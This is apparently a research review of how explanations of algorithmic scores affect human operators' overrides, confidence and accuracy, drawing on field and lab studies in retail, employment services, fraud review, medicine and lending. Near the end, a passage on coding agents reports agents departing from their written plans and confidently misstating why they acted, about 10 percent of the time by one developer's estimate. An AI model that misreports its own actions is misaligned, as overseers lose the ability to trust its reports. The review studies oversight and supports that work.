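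Judging from the interviews, allocators also accepted the opaque model's recommendations more readily because they knew that respected peers had helped to develop and test it. People who are unsure what to do often follow others with similar knowledge, which DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing. They attribute the higher acceptance to peer involvement combined with a model that allocators could not interrogate, not to opacity alone.

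### Other differences between the two models

The experiment compared two models, so it did not isolate the effect of an explanation as a recommendation-only condition does. The models used different data and could recommend different quantities for the same store, and peers had endorsed only one of them. A three-week average also does not account for a holiday next week, so an allocator would have good reason to adjust its recommendation, but the same adjustment to the machine-learning model's recommendation would count the holiday twice.

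DeStefano and colleagues report that the two models performed about equally well. If following either model would have produced the same sales, the worse results with the readable model must come from the allocators' changes. But those changes may not have reduced sales. For example, if following either model would have sold 100 items, allocators might have lowered this to 97 with the readable moving average and 99 with the opaque model, or raised it to 101 and 103. The readable model does worse in both cases, but the company would gain by forbidding overrides only in the first.

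Performance that is equal on average can also differ widely in particular weeks. Still, these decisions affected real sales, and they are evidence against the assumption that staff will follow a model more often if they can understand it. They are little help in predicting what would happen if Tapestry added a score breakdown to its machine-learning model. To test that, researchers could show one group of allocators the model's recommendations with an explanation and another group the same model's recommendations without one, and tell a random half of each group that colleagues had helped to build the model. MIT's repository still lists the study by DeStefano and colleagues as a working paper.

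Peer involvement could by itself account for part of the gap. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people estimating Airbnb rental prices took more of an algorithm's advice when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise. In a field study by Liu and colleagues, ride-sharing drivers were less likely to go where an algorithm sent them if other drivers were doing something else, or if the advice contradicted their own experience of the place.

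### Simple rules that disappoint

Laboratory experiments have come closer to isolating the effect of understanding. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues gave participants algorithmic advice for a forecasting task. The algorithm was simple but optimal, so nobody could improve on its advice. Only one group was told how it worked. That group understood the algorithm better, but valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

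The view predicts this result, and here both groups had the same algorithm. However, overconfident troubleshooting may not be the reason. In later experiments, reported in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) gave participants identical advice but varied how complex the algorithm was and how much they revealed about it. The earlier discussion paper, by Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), reports that people who thought an algorithm too simple used its advice far less, while thinking it too complex had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that managers can safely reveal a complex algorithm, even one that staff don't fully understand, but that revealing a simple one risks disappointing staff.

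A three-week average is one of the simplest forecasting models. Tapestry's allocators may have overruled it because they thought it too crude for the job, without troubleshooting any particular recommendation. If understanding a model makes people overconfident, a company should be wary of explaining any model. If people are instead disappointed by a model's simplicity, the company needs to worry only about explaining simple ones, although a chart of four bars could make a complicated model look simple too.

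Other comparisons of readable and opaque models have not found excessive overriding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model worked did not reliably use it more, but they made slightly smaller errors than people who could not. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* controlled for what people already believed and found that readable models can lead people to rely on them more than the available information justifies, though the amount of overreliance varied between models. An organisation therefore can't infer its override rate from whether its model is readable.

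### Counsellors at a public employment service

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) tested score breakdowns with a single model in a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. When people register as unemployed, a counsellor has to assess their risk of long-term unemployment, defined as being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. The researchers built a model with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The model gave each person a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high.

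The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. At three, 77 counsellors saw the score and the rating. At the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six inputs selected by their Shapley values. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the person's risk the most. Counsellors could keep the model's rating or replace it, and they rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

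Wan and colleagues expected trouble where the model contradicted the counsellors' existing beliefs. To find such a conflict, they analysed the control group, whose ratings no explanation could have influenced. One regression showed which characteristics were associated with a high-risk prediction, and another showed which were associated with counsellors raising or lowering the rating. The clearest conflict was over college education. The model tended to rate graduates as higher risks than otherwise similar people, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

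Wan and colleagues theorize that a list of reasons can draw too much of a counsellor's attention to one item. Suppose a 58-year-old graduate gets a high rating, and the listed reasons include age and college education. The counsellor thinks a degree helps people find work, sees it listed as a risk and concludes that the model is wrong. Objecting to the degree distracts the counsellor from the other reasons, including age, which may justify the rating. The researchers call this causal overattribution, meaning the counsellor gives one characteristic too much weight as a cause. Without the list, the same counsellor might have considered the degree as one fact among several.

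The analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. When the explanation did not list college education, final assessments were 3.5 percentage points less accurate at the centres with explanations than at those without. When it did, they were 13.9 points less accurate. For the control group, "listed" means that college education would have been among the six reasons if the counsellor had seen them. The coefficients in the researchers' other regressions also give separate estimates for ratings that counsellors kept and ratings they overrode:

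| Effect of showing the explanation | College education not listed | College education listed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all high-risk cases | −3.5 points | −13.9 points |
| Accuracy, rating kept | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Accuracy, rating overridden | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |
| Confidence (1 to 5), rating kept | −0.01 | +0.17 |
| Confidence (1 to 5), rating overridden | +0.10 | −0.06 |

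Most of the harm came from the overrides. Counsellors who saw college education on the list and overrode the rating were wrong far more often than counsellors who overrode similar cases without a list. They were also slightly less confident, so overconfident troubleshooting doesn't explain their errors well. Allocators at Tapestry apparently overruled the model because they felt sure they understood it, whereas the counsellors seem to have noticed a contradiction and handled it badly.

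The counsellors' belief about graduates also had some value. In the control group, overrides were generally 43 points less accurate than ratings that counsellors kept, but only 16 points less accurate in cases where the explanation would have listed college education. Counsellors who saw no explanation were evidently using something in those cases that improved their overrides, and showing the explanation removed much of this advantage. This supports the idea that the explanation narrowed counsellors' attention, although nobody measured where they looked.

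None of the regressions uses whether a rating was overridden as its outcome, so the experiment is evidence of worse overrides but not of more frequent ones. The researchers randomised the explanations, but counsellors chose which ratings to override, and an explanation could have changed that choice. The kept and overridden cases may therefore differ in ways that the regression does not capture.

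With only six job centres, any general difference between the two sets of centres could be mistaken for an effect of explanations. The regressions adjust for the risk score and the calendar quarter, but not for the centre. If just 1 percent of the variation in accuracy came from differences between centres, the margin of error on the 3.5-point loss would more than triple, and the loss could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the extra loss for graduates is stronger, because a centre that was less accurate overall would be less accurate with everyone else too. It would still be misleading if the centres differed in how well they judged graduates in particular.

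The experiment's timing also matters, because its last months fell in the Covid-19 pandemic and people who registered in late 2019 were looking for work during it. More high-risk predictions come true in a bad labour market, so a counsellor who overrode one would be wrong more often than in normal times. Wan and colleagues accept that conflict could improve decisions if the counsellors' beliefs reflected something the model had missed, and that an organisation can't tell in advance whether it will. They recommend explaining to counsellors why the model associates a characteristic with higher risk, and telling them how their cases turned out, which these counsellors never learned.

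### What operators know and the model does not

Operators often have information that the model lacks. A store manager might know that the road outside will be closed next week, and a counsellor may hear that a client already has a job offer. Organisations that keep a person involved partly for this reason should want overrides in such cases, where a low override rate would be a bad sign.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied how people use such information. Their hypothesis was that people settle on a compromise between their own estimate and the algorithm's:

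final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

and keep the weight w the same from case to case, whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

A hypothetical example shows the flaw in this view. An algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. The operator knows that a local festival will add 60 to sales of one of them, but the algorithm has no access to this information. Apart from the festival's effect, the algorithm's estimates are exact, while the operator's are always 30 too high.

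| | Festival product (true sales 160) | Ordinary product (true sales 100) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the algorithm's estimate | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Use own estimate | 190 | 130 | 30 |
| Constant weight of one half | 145 | 115 | 15 |
| Algorithm's estimate plus 60 for the festival | 160 | 100 | 0 |

The compromise beats both the algorithm and the operator, which may be why people fall into the habit. But no constant weight on the operator's estimate can suit both products, because the right weight would be two thirds for the festival product and zero for the ordinary one. The compromise therefore changes the algorithm's estimate too little for the festival product and too much for the ordinary one. It is better to start from the algorithm's estimate and change it only for the festival.

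Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average the algorithm's prediction with their own using a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25 percent, even though the algorithm remained a black box. In a third, the researchers steered people towards changing the algorithm's prediction only to account for what they alone knew, instead of averaging, which cut the error by 34 percent.

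A list of inputs doesn't show how the model weighs them or why it gave a particular score, but it lets operators work out what the model omits. If allocators know that the model already includes holidays but has no data on road closures, they have good reason to adjust stock for a closure but none to add stock for a holiday. By contrast, the counsellors' display highlighted six facts that the model had already taken into account, which encouraged counsellors to judge them a second time.

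### When extra overrides pay off

On yes-or-no decisions, a simple condition determines whether an explanation that increases overrides is worth having. Let s be the share of the extra overrides that correct an error, M the cost of a missed error and W the cost of a wrong override. The extra overrides reduce total costs if

s > W / (W + M)

If overriding a correct output does as much harm as missing an error, more than half of the extra overrides must be right for them to help overall. If a missed error does three times as much harm, a quarter is enough. For a model that is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the operator would then have to choose cases in which the error rate is at least 25 percent. Operators can do this if they have information the model lacks, but probably not if they just dislike its reasoning in general.

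The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes two field experiments that suggest where operators can improve on an algorithm. At an American chain of car-parts shops, Kesavan and colleagues found that letting people adjust the inputs to the inventory algorithm's forecasts raised profits by 4.92 percent on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, those with little sales history and those from large suppliers. Algorithms have little to learn from when a product's sales history is short, which may explain why human judgement added more for those products.

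In the other experiment, by Wang and colleagues, loan evaluators worked with an algorithm under four conditions that varied how much information they had and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four, evaluators working with the algorithm outperformed both evaluators alone and the algorithm alone, so seeing the rationale was not essential. The benefit grew when evaluators overrode the algorithm because of inconsistencies in its behaviour. An inconsistency is a better reason to override than disagreement over a single input, because it can reveal a fault in the algorithm without relying on the evaluator's own beliefs.

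Some bad overrides are predictable. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied field experiments in which people intervened in algorithmic pricing. They found that the interventions varied widely in quality and could reduce profits, particularly those that a forecast had marked in advance as likely to do badly. A company could therefore ask for a second opinion on interventions forecast to do badly and allow the rest, instead of hiding the model's reasoning from everyone.

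Hiding how a model works may not address the main cause of excessive overriding. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information, and less because they underrated the AI. If that holds for other operators, they need to learn about their own accuracy at least as much as about the model. In another experiment, Dargnies and colleagues gave managers feedback on how well they had chosen job candidates, and the share who delegated hiring to an algorithm rose from 34 to 50 percent. IESE Business School reports that at the fashion retailer Zara, clearer feedback on the revenue from managers' own pricing decisions led those who had overridden the pricing tool most to follow it more.

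## The view that explanations change confidence and speed but not decisions

On the fourth view, operators who see an explanation decide much as they would with the score alone, but they feel surer of their decisions and take a different amount of time over them, usually more. In signal detection terms, neither their sensitivity nor their criterion for overriding changes. On the other three views, explanations do move decisions, whether towards the right answer, towards the model or away from it. If the fourth view is right, adding an explanation panel usually takes up staff time and does little except make operators more confident.

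Much of the evidence comes from three studies of fraud review and similar risk decisions, all involving researchers at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Commercial interest is unlikely to be the reason for the disappointing results for explanations, because such results do little to sell the software.

### A sample that was half fraud

Jesus and colleagues had three analysts at the online retailer review 1,300 purchases, half of them fraudulent. The analysts saw 200 purchases with the case data only, 200 with the score added, and 300 with each of three kinds of score breakdown. The first used Shapley values. The second, LIME, makes small random changes to the inputs and fits a simple formula to the model's resulting scores. The third, TreeInterpreter, follows a purchase through the model's decision trees and records how each input changes the score.

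| | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest purchases declined | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Score added | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Score and Shapley values | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts a quarter faster and apparently much less accurate. Their accuracy was 51 percent, no better than tossing a coin or approving everything. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which counts as significant only because the study used a threshold of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. At that threshold, about one in ten comparisons where no real difference exists will appear significant.

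Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The researchers chose their sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 8. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as statistically significant, which contradicts the original paper.

The three breakdowns often listed different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 percent of their listed inputs. LIME used just 34 of the model's 111 inputs, compared with 107 for TreeInterpreter, and one input appeared in nine out of ten LIME explanations. The analysts rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly, and they took significantly longer with it than with TreeInterpreter. Yet accuracy differed by only about three points across the three breakdowns.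 If the analysts had relied heavily on the listed reasons, their results should have varied more.

### The same analysts under working conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought the task closer to the analysts' normal work. The same three people reviewed new purchases at the real fraud rate of 15 percent and could now escalate them. The main measure was dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

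| | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Score added | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Score and Shapley values | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
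| Score and random inputs (placebo) | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant details (placebo) | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score again saved time, and this time accuracy also rose. Analysts said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score, compared with 12 percent without it. Adding real explanations raised that share by more than ten percentage points. They also added 6 to 16 seconds to each purchase, although the smallest increase, with LIME, was not statistically significant. None of the breakdowns significantly changed dollar regret, accuracy or the escalation rate.

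Analysts who saw placebo explanations, which listed six inputs picked at random, lost the retailer about as much money, measured as dollar regret, as analysts who saw the inputs that had driven the score. The placebos did not make analysts more confident than they were with the score alone. The real explanations did, but they did not measurably improve decisions.

The times in the table include an assumed ten minutes of a senior analyst's work for each escalated purchase. Excluding that time, analysts spent about 44 seconds on a purchase with only the case data and 38 with the score, so most of the score's 28-second saving came from fewer escalations. They took at least as long with placebo explanations, which showed irrelevant details (49 to 53 seconds), as with real ones (42 to 49 seconds).

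### Why the two studies disagree

Neither study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. The studies differ mainly on the score itself, which was associated with an 11-point fall in accuracy in the first study and a rise of almost 6 points in the second.

The fraud rate is an obvious suspect. If f is the share of purchases that are fraudulent, then

accuracy = f × share of fraud caught + (1 − f) × share of honest purchases approved

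At a 15 percent fraud rate, the rates that Jesus and colleagues measured give an accuracy of 77 percent with the case data, 72 percent with the score and 78 to 80 percent with explanations. The score still looks harmful, but accuracy is now slightly higher with explanations than with the case data alone. At a 50 percent fraud rate, the later results give 65 percent with the case data and 69 percent with the score, so the score still looks helpful in those results.

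The different mix of purchases therefore cannot explain the disagreement by arithmetic alone, but it could have changed how the analysts behaved. They knew from daily work how risky a purchase with a given score usually is. In the first study's sample, which had extra frauds, a purchase with the same score was much riskier, so analysts who relied on that experience would have approved too many.

The choice of metric explains why the second study's accuracy gain did not count as a success. At a fraud rate of 15 percent, an analyst who approved every purchase would be 85 percent accurate, better than the real analysts were in any condition. But if all purchases had the same value, that analyst would lose the retailer about 13 percent of its possible revenue, more than the real analysts lost in any condition. The score helped analysts decline fewer honest customers, but they caught almost the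 same share of fraud with or without it, and missed fraud costs the retailer most.

The option to escalate matters less, because analysts used it for at most 6 percent of purchases, too few to turn an 11-point loss into a 6-point gain. It matters much more when comparing times, because only the later study counted a senior colleague's work in the analysts' times.

The order of the conditions was the same in both studies, so order alone cannot account for the difference. But by the second study, each analyst had already reviewed about 300 purchases with explanations in the first, and may have learned from this how to interpret the score. Chance probably played a part as well. With 200 purchases in each of the first two stages, the 11-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points.

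### What three analysts cannot rule out

In the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts caught 49.3 percent of fraud with the score alone and 38.4 to 40.5 percent when one of three breakdowns was added. The difference was not statistically significant, but each condition had only about 75 frauds, too few to rule out a large effect. Pooling the three breakdowns gives a fall of 10 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly a fall of 23 points to a rise of 3. The breakdowns may have done no harm, or they may have led analysts to miss nearly half of the frauds they would otherwise have caught.

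Analysts also declined fewer purchases overall with a breakdown (12.2 to 15.5 percent) than without one (17.0 percent). Amarasinghe and colleagues report no significant differences in decision rates. But a standard test comparing the lowest rate, LIME's 12.2 percent, with the 17.0 percent gives a p-value of about 0.03 before correction for multiple comparisons, which is reason enough to doubt that decisions stayed the same.

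The explanations may not have caused the shift. Analysts approved 81 percent of purchases with the score, between 82 and 85 percent with breakdowns, and almost 86 percent with the two placebos, which came last. Analysts who grew steadily more lenient over the 3,500 purchases would produce the same pattern, whatever the panel showed.

It is also unclear what the shift means for overrides, because the researchers set no cut-off that would turn the score into a recommendation. Approving more purchases could therefore mean following the model more often or less often.

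The practical result for this retailer is more certain because the three analysts were its entire review staff. With two of the three breakdowns, they took significantly longer to review each purchase and produced no measurable saving for the retailer.

### Eight versions of the same chart

The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues was larger, with 37 participants, but only five were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets: one on risks in pregnancy, two on credit, one on income and one on real card payments. Participants marked each case as a risk or not and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. When they saw an explanation, they also rated it as clear or confusing.

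All eight explanations were bar charts of Shapley values that differed only in how the software filled in the unknown inputs. The table compares each one with no explanation, except in the clarity column, which compares it with the average explanation. The first three columns of figures are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The last column gives the typical decision time as a multiple of the time without an explanation.

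| Unknown inputs replaced with | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| Random values within a set range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| Other cases' values, drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Other cases' values, drawn separately for each input | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
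| Values from copies of the case, altered to change the model's output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.04 |

None of the eight variants significantly changed accuracy, but the estimates for single variants are imprecise. If participants were right 75 percent of the time without an explanation, the 95 percent intervals would reach down to 61 percent for the worst variant and up to 84 percent for the best. The eight estimates are more informative together. Estimated accuracy was higher with four variants and lower with the other four, as one would expect if score breakdowns had no general effect.

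Three of the eight variants clearly raised confidence. The largest odds ratio was 1.58. If participants felt strong confidence in 30 percent of decisions without an explanation, this would raise the share to about 40 percent. The researchers call the increase consistent, but two variants hardly changed confidence.

Clearer charts did not reliably make people more confident. Participants found the chart clearest when the software drew each missing value separately, but this had no statistically significant effect on their confidence. The chart that raised confidence most was not rated significantly clearer than average. Two variants slowed the typical decision, by 16 and 11 percent, and participants rated both as confusing. They may have spent the extra time trying to understand the charts.

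Developers often use automatic tests to choose between breakdowns. One such test measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain when the inputs that a breakdown ranks highest are removed. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that good results on these tests were not associated with greater clarity or confidence among users. Users were less confident with charts that concentrated on a few inputs, which designers tend to think are easier to use.

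Participants were far more likely to be wrong when the model's score was far from the truth, which is where a useful explanation would have helped most. Accuracy could also have stayed the same even if participants accepted more scores, both right and wrong. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a general benefit from score breakdowns than against the view that explanations raise acceptance.

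### Doctors choosing doses

A dose can change by any amount, so it measures influence more finely than a choice between approving and declining. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each written case, the doctors chose an hourly dose of fluid and a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. They saw the patient's data alone, or with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestions and an explanation. Each doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each.

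The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without help. With the explanation added, the shift was 85. The average shift in the other drug's dose was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors took 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 with the suggestion alone, which was not a significant difference.

Sepsis treatment has no agreed right dose for each patient, so these figures measure influence on doctors but cannot show whether they resisted bad suggestions. The result is still fairly strong evidence that explanations do not persuade people, because it comes from many more professionals than the fraud studies and the researchers varied the order of the cases.

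Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The doctors may already have changed their decisions as much as they were willing to in response to the suggestion alone. The explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone, or doctors may have quickly formed a habit of using or ignoring it. Some doctors commented that the factors listed in the explanation did not seem medically plausible.

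A more specific problem may be that the explanation gave doctors little help in checking the suggested dose. The software sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. Doctors could see from this list why the software put the patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should receive that dose.

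The doctors gave the explanations an average rating of about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Those who rated them higher did not follow the explained suggestions any more closely, so an organisation could not have used a survey of these doctors to tell which of them the explanations influenced.

### Written explanations

Narratives might work better than lists and charts because they are easier to follow. *Quality Without Usefulness* tested this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned Shapley values into short texts, using a method that had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 on qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two models then stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgements about the forecasts.

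In one experiment, the model acting as the reader judged how far off a forecast was. It always saw the input data, the Shapley values and figures on the forecasting model's past accuracy. It was right 45.0 percent of the time without a text, 47.9 percent with a text about that week's forecast, and 45.8 percent with a placebo text about a different week. These differences were well within chance. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the text about that week and 3.90 with the placebo text, although the increase with the placebo text narrowly missed statistical significance.

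The experiment most relevant to oversight does not fit the view that decisions stay the same. The researchers corrupted some of the input data to make the forecasts unreliable. Readers flagged 30 percent of these forecasts as unreliable without a text but only 15 percent with one. With a text, they also wrongly flagged fewer sound forecasts, 1.7 percent compared with 5 percent. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.09, while the criterion rose from 1.08 to 1.58. The texts made readers more willing to accept any forecast, as the view that explanations raise acceptance predicts.

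Language models may be a poor substitute for people here. The fraud analysts felt less confident with placebos than with real explanations, whereas the models' confidence was about the same with wrong and right text. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a result in people similar to the first one. Participants answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly on their own, 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after they also saw an explanation, while their confidence rose. They went through the three stages in that order for each question, so they may have settled on an answer before the explanation appeared.

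Other recent experiments support the claim about decisions better than the claim about confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, about 200 people rated their confidence at 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and at 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that explanations did not change how much of the AI's advice people accepted or how confident they were, although people said they valued the explanations.

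In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions. They agreed with the AI 58.9 percent of the time without explanations and 56.6 percent with them, a difference well within chance, and their confidence barely changed. But the decisions became fairer, as the title indicates, so the explanations may have changed which recommendations people overrode, even if they didn't change how many.

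### Displays designed for the decision

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested general-purpose displays that weren't designed for the decision at hand. Jessica Hullman makes this argument, which she developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* They want anyone who proposes a new kind of explanation to state which decision it should improve and how people should use it.

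Their reasoning starts from an ideal decision-maker who has the case data and knows exactly how the data relate to the outcome. A score breakdown is worthless to this person, because the software computes it from data that they already have and can interpret perfectly. Real operators are not ideal, so a breakdown may still help them see something in the data that they would otherwise have missed. The most it can add is therefore

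largest possible benefit = ideal decision-maker's performance − operators' performance without the explanation

If this gap is small, no explanation of that kind can help much, and researchers learn more about the task than about the explanation from an experiment that finds no benefit. Hullman recommends estimating the gap before testing a display on people. Researchers can do this by checking how much the case data would improve on the best fixed decision, such as approving everything, and how much the data would add to people's existing judgements.

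In the fraud studies, analysts with the score lost the retailer 8.9 percent of possible revenue, compared with about 13 percent if they had approved everything. An ideal analyst with the same data might lose 3 percent, which would mean that much better decisions were possible and the breakdowns didn't help analysts make them. Or the data might be so ambiguous that even an ideal analyst would lose 8 percent, leaving almost nothing for an explanation to improve. The second possibility is serious because the system sends analysts mainly the purchases that its model could not classify with confidence.

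In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted inputs compared with past decisions. They also suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen so that the most relevant information stood out. This would be meant to save them some searching, whereas the breakdown added a panel to read.

Some evidence suggests that a purpose-built display can change decisions. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a tool that directs people investigating security alerts to the most important features of each alert. Participants classified 65.4 percent of alerts correctly without the tool and 86.5 percent with it. Most of the gain came from false positives, which no participant classified correctly without the tool but 53.8 percent did with it.

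The reported percentages imply a tiny sample of 13 participants and four alerts in each condition. The comparison was with people who had no tool, so it cannot separate the effect of the display from that of any advice that came with it. In another version, participants could see all the features as well as the selected ones, and their accuracy was 65.4 percent, no better than without the tool. They switched between the two views, and some followed their own reading of the full set. Participants always used this version last, so fatigue may have contributed to the result.

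The heatmaps at the Siemens factory support the reply more strongly, because the researchers compared them with the score alone. An equivalent of the heatmaps is harder to design for fraud review, where there is no visible fault to point to.

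## Whether operators read and check explanations

Each of the four views assumes something about what operators do with an explanation. To use an explanation to correct a model error, an operator has to look at it, read it, compare it with the case and be willing to override the model. If operators take each step 80 percent of the time, they will correct only 41 percent of the errors they would otherwise have missed, even if the explanation always reveals the error. An experiment that finds no benefit may therefore have tested a useless explanation, or a useful one that few operators read.

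### Choosing not to look

In most of the experiments so far, the explanation appeared on the screen automatically, but in Chan's lending experiment it was optional. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that 2,512 online participants reviewed pairs of $10,000 loan requests from unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI gave one borrower a default risk below 10 percent and the other above 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation on which loan to fund, or override it and approve both. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

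In Chan's *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80 percent of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. A bonus tied to repayment made participants more eager to see the scores but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, so participants were mainly avoiding information about discrimination.

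Participants had a financial reason to avoid the explanation. Chan found that when an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 percent. Treating them equally meant backing a borrower who would probably default. Other participants could fine people who had accepted biased recommendations to earn a bonus, and they set fines 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

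The bonus explains only a small part of the lack of interest, because many people with a fixed bonus didn't look either. They may have thought the explanation wasn't worth their time. Professional loan officers might look more often, since their employer can ask them to justify a decision.

In a second experiment, Chan tested whether people recognise when an explanation would be useful. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the applicant had spent that time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a high-risk rating based on the gap would now look like a mistake. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent. After Chan took them through the reasoning, it rose by 23.7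 percent. Operators who have information the model lacks may therefore skip explanations when they would be most useful, though a short lesson might help.

People can also reject a recommendation without asking for the reasons. In *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence* (Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), 363 business students played hosts on a rental site. Each student set a price, received advice from a human or an AI to raise or lower it, and could ask for an explanation before setting a final price. Following the advice would always have increased expected revenue.

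Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* reports that only half the students asked for an explanation of the pricing advice they received, and that they asked the AI adviser less often than the human one. Many of those who asked still kept their own price. Jenkin and colleagues conclude that asking had a limited effect on whether students took the advice. However, students who already doubted the advice may have been more likely to ask, which could hide an effect of the explanations.

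### Reading the plan instead of the work

Coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, often write a plan before they start. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise such agents. Many treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent would do, and checked it instead of reading all the code. They rarely watched the agent at work. One explained that checking every step is "not scalable if I have to move fast".

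This shortcut fails when the agent departs from its plan. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about why it did something 10 percent of the time, and said it sounded confident even then. Some developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or trusted an answer more when two agents agreed on it. Developers were more careful when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

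Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as Dhanorkar and colleagues, and most gave their agents small tasks that were easy to check afterward. The researchers did not compare plans with the resulting code, so the interviews show how developers save effort but not how many errors they miss by doing so.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured missed errors directly in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 online participants an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted an error in three of the plans. Before giving feedback, some participants answered quiz questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

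People who took the quiz missed the fewest errors and reported no greater workload. They missed significantly fewer errors than the group with the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than the group with no questions. When the researchers adjusted for the task and for personal traits, the quiz group was less accurate than the group with no questions. The paper's conclusion that the quiz reduced overreliance is therefore doubtful. According to the logs, people typically opened several quiz questions when only one was compulsory, so they engaged with the plan, but this didn't clearly help them find its errors.

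### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

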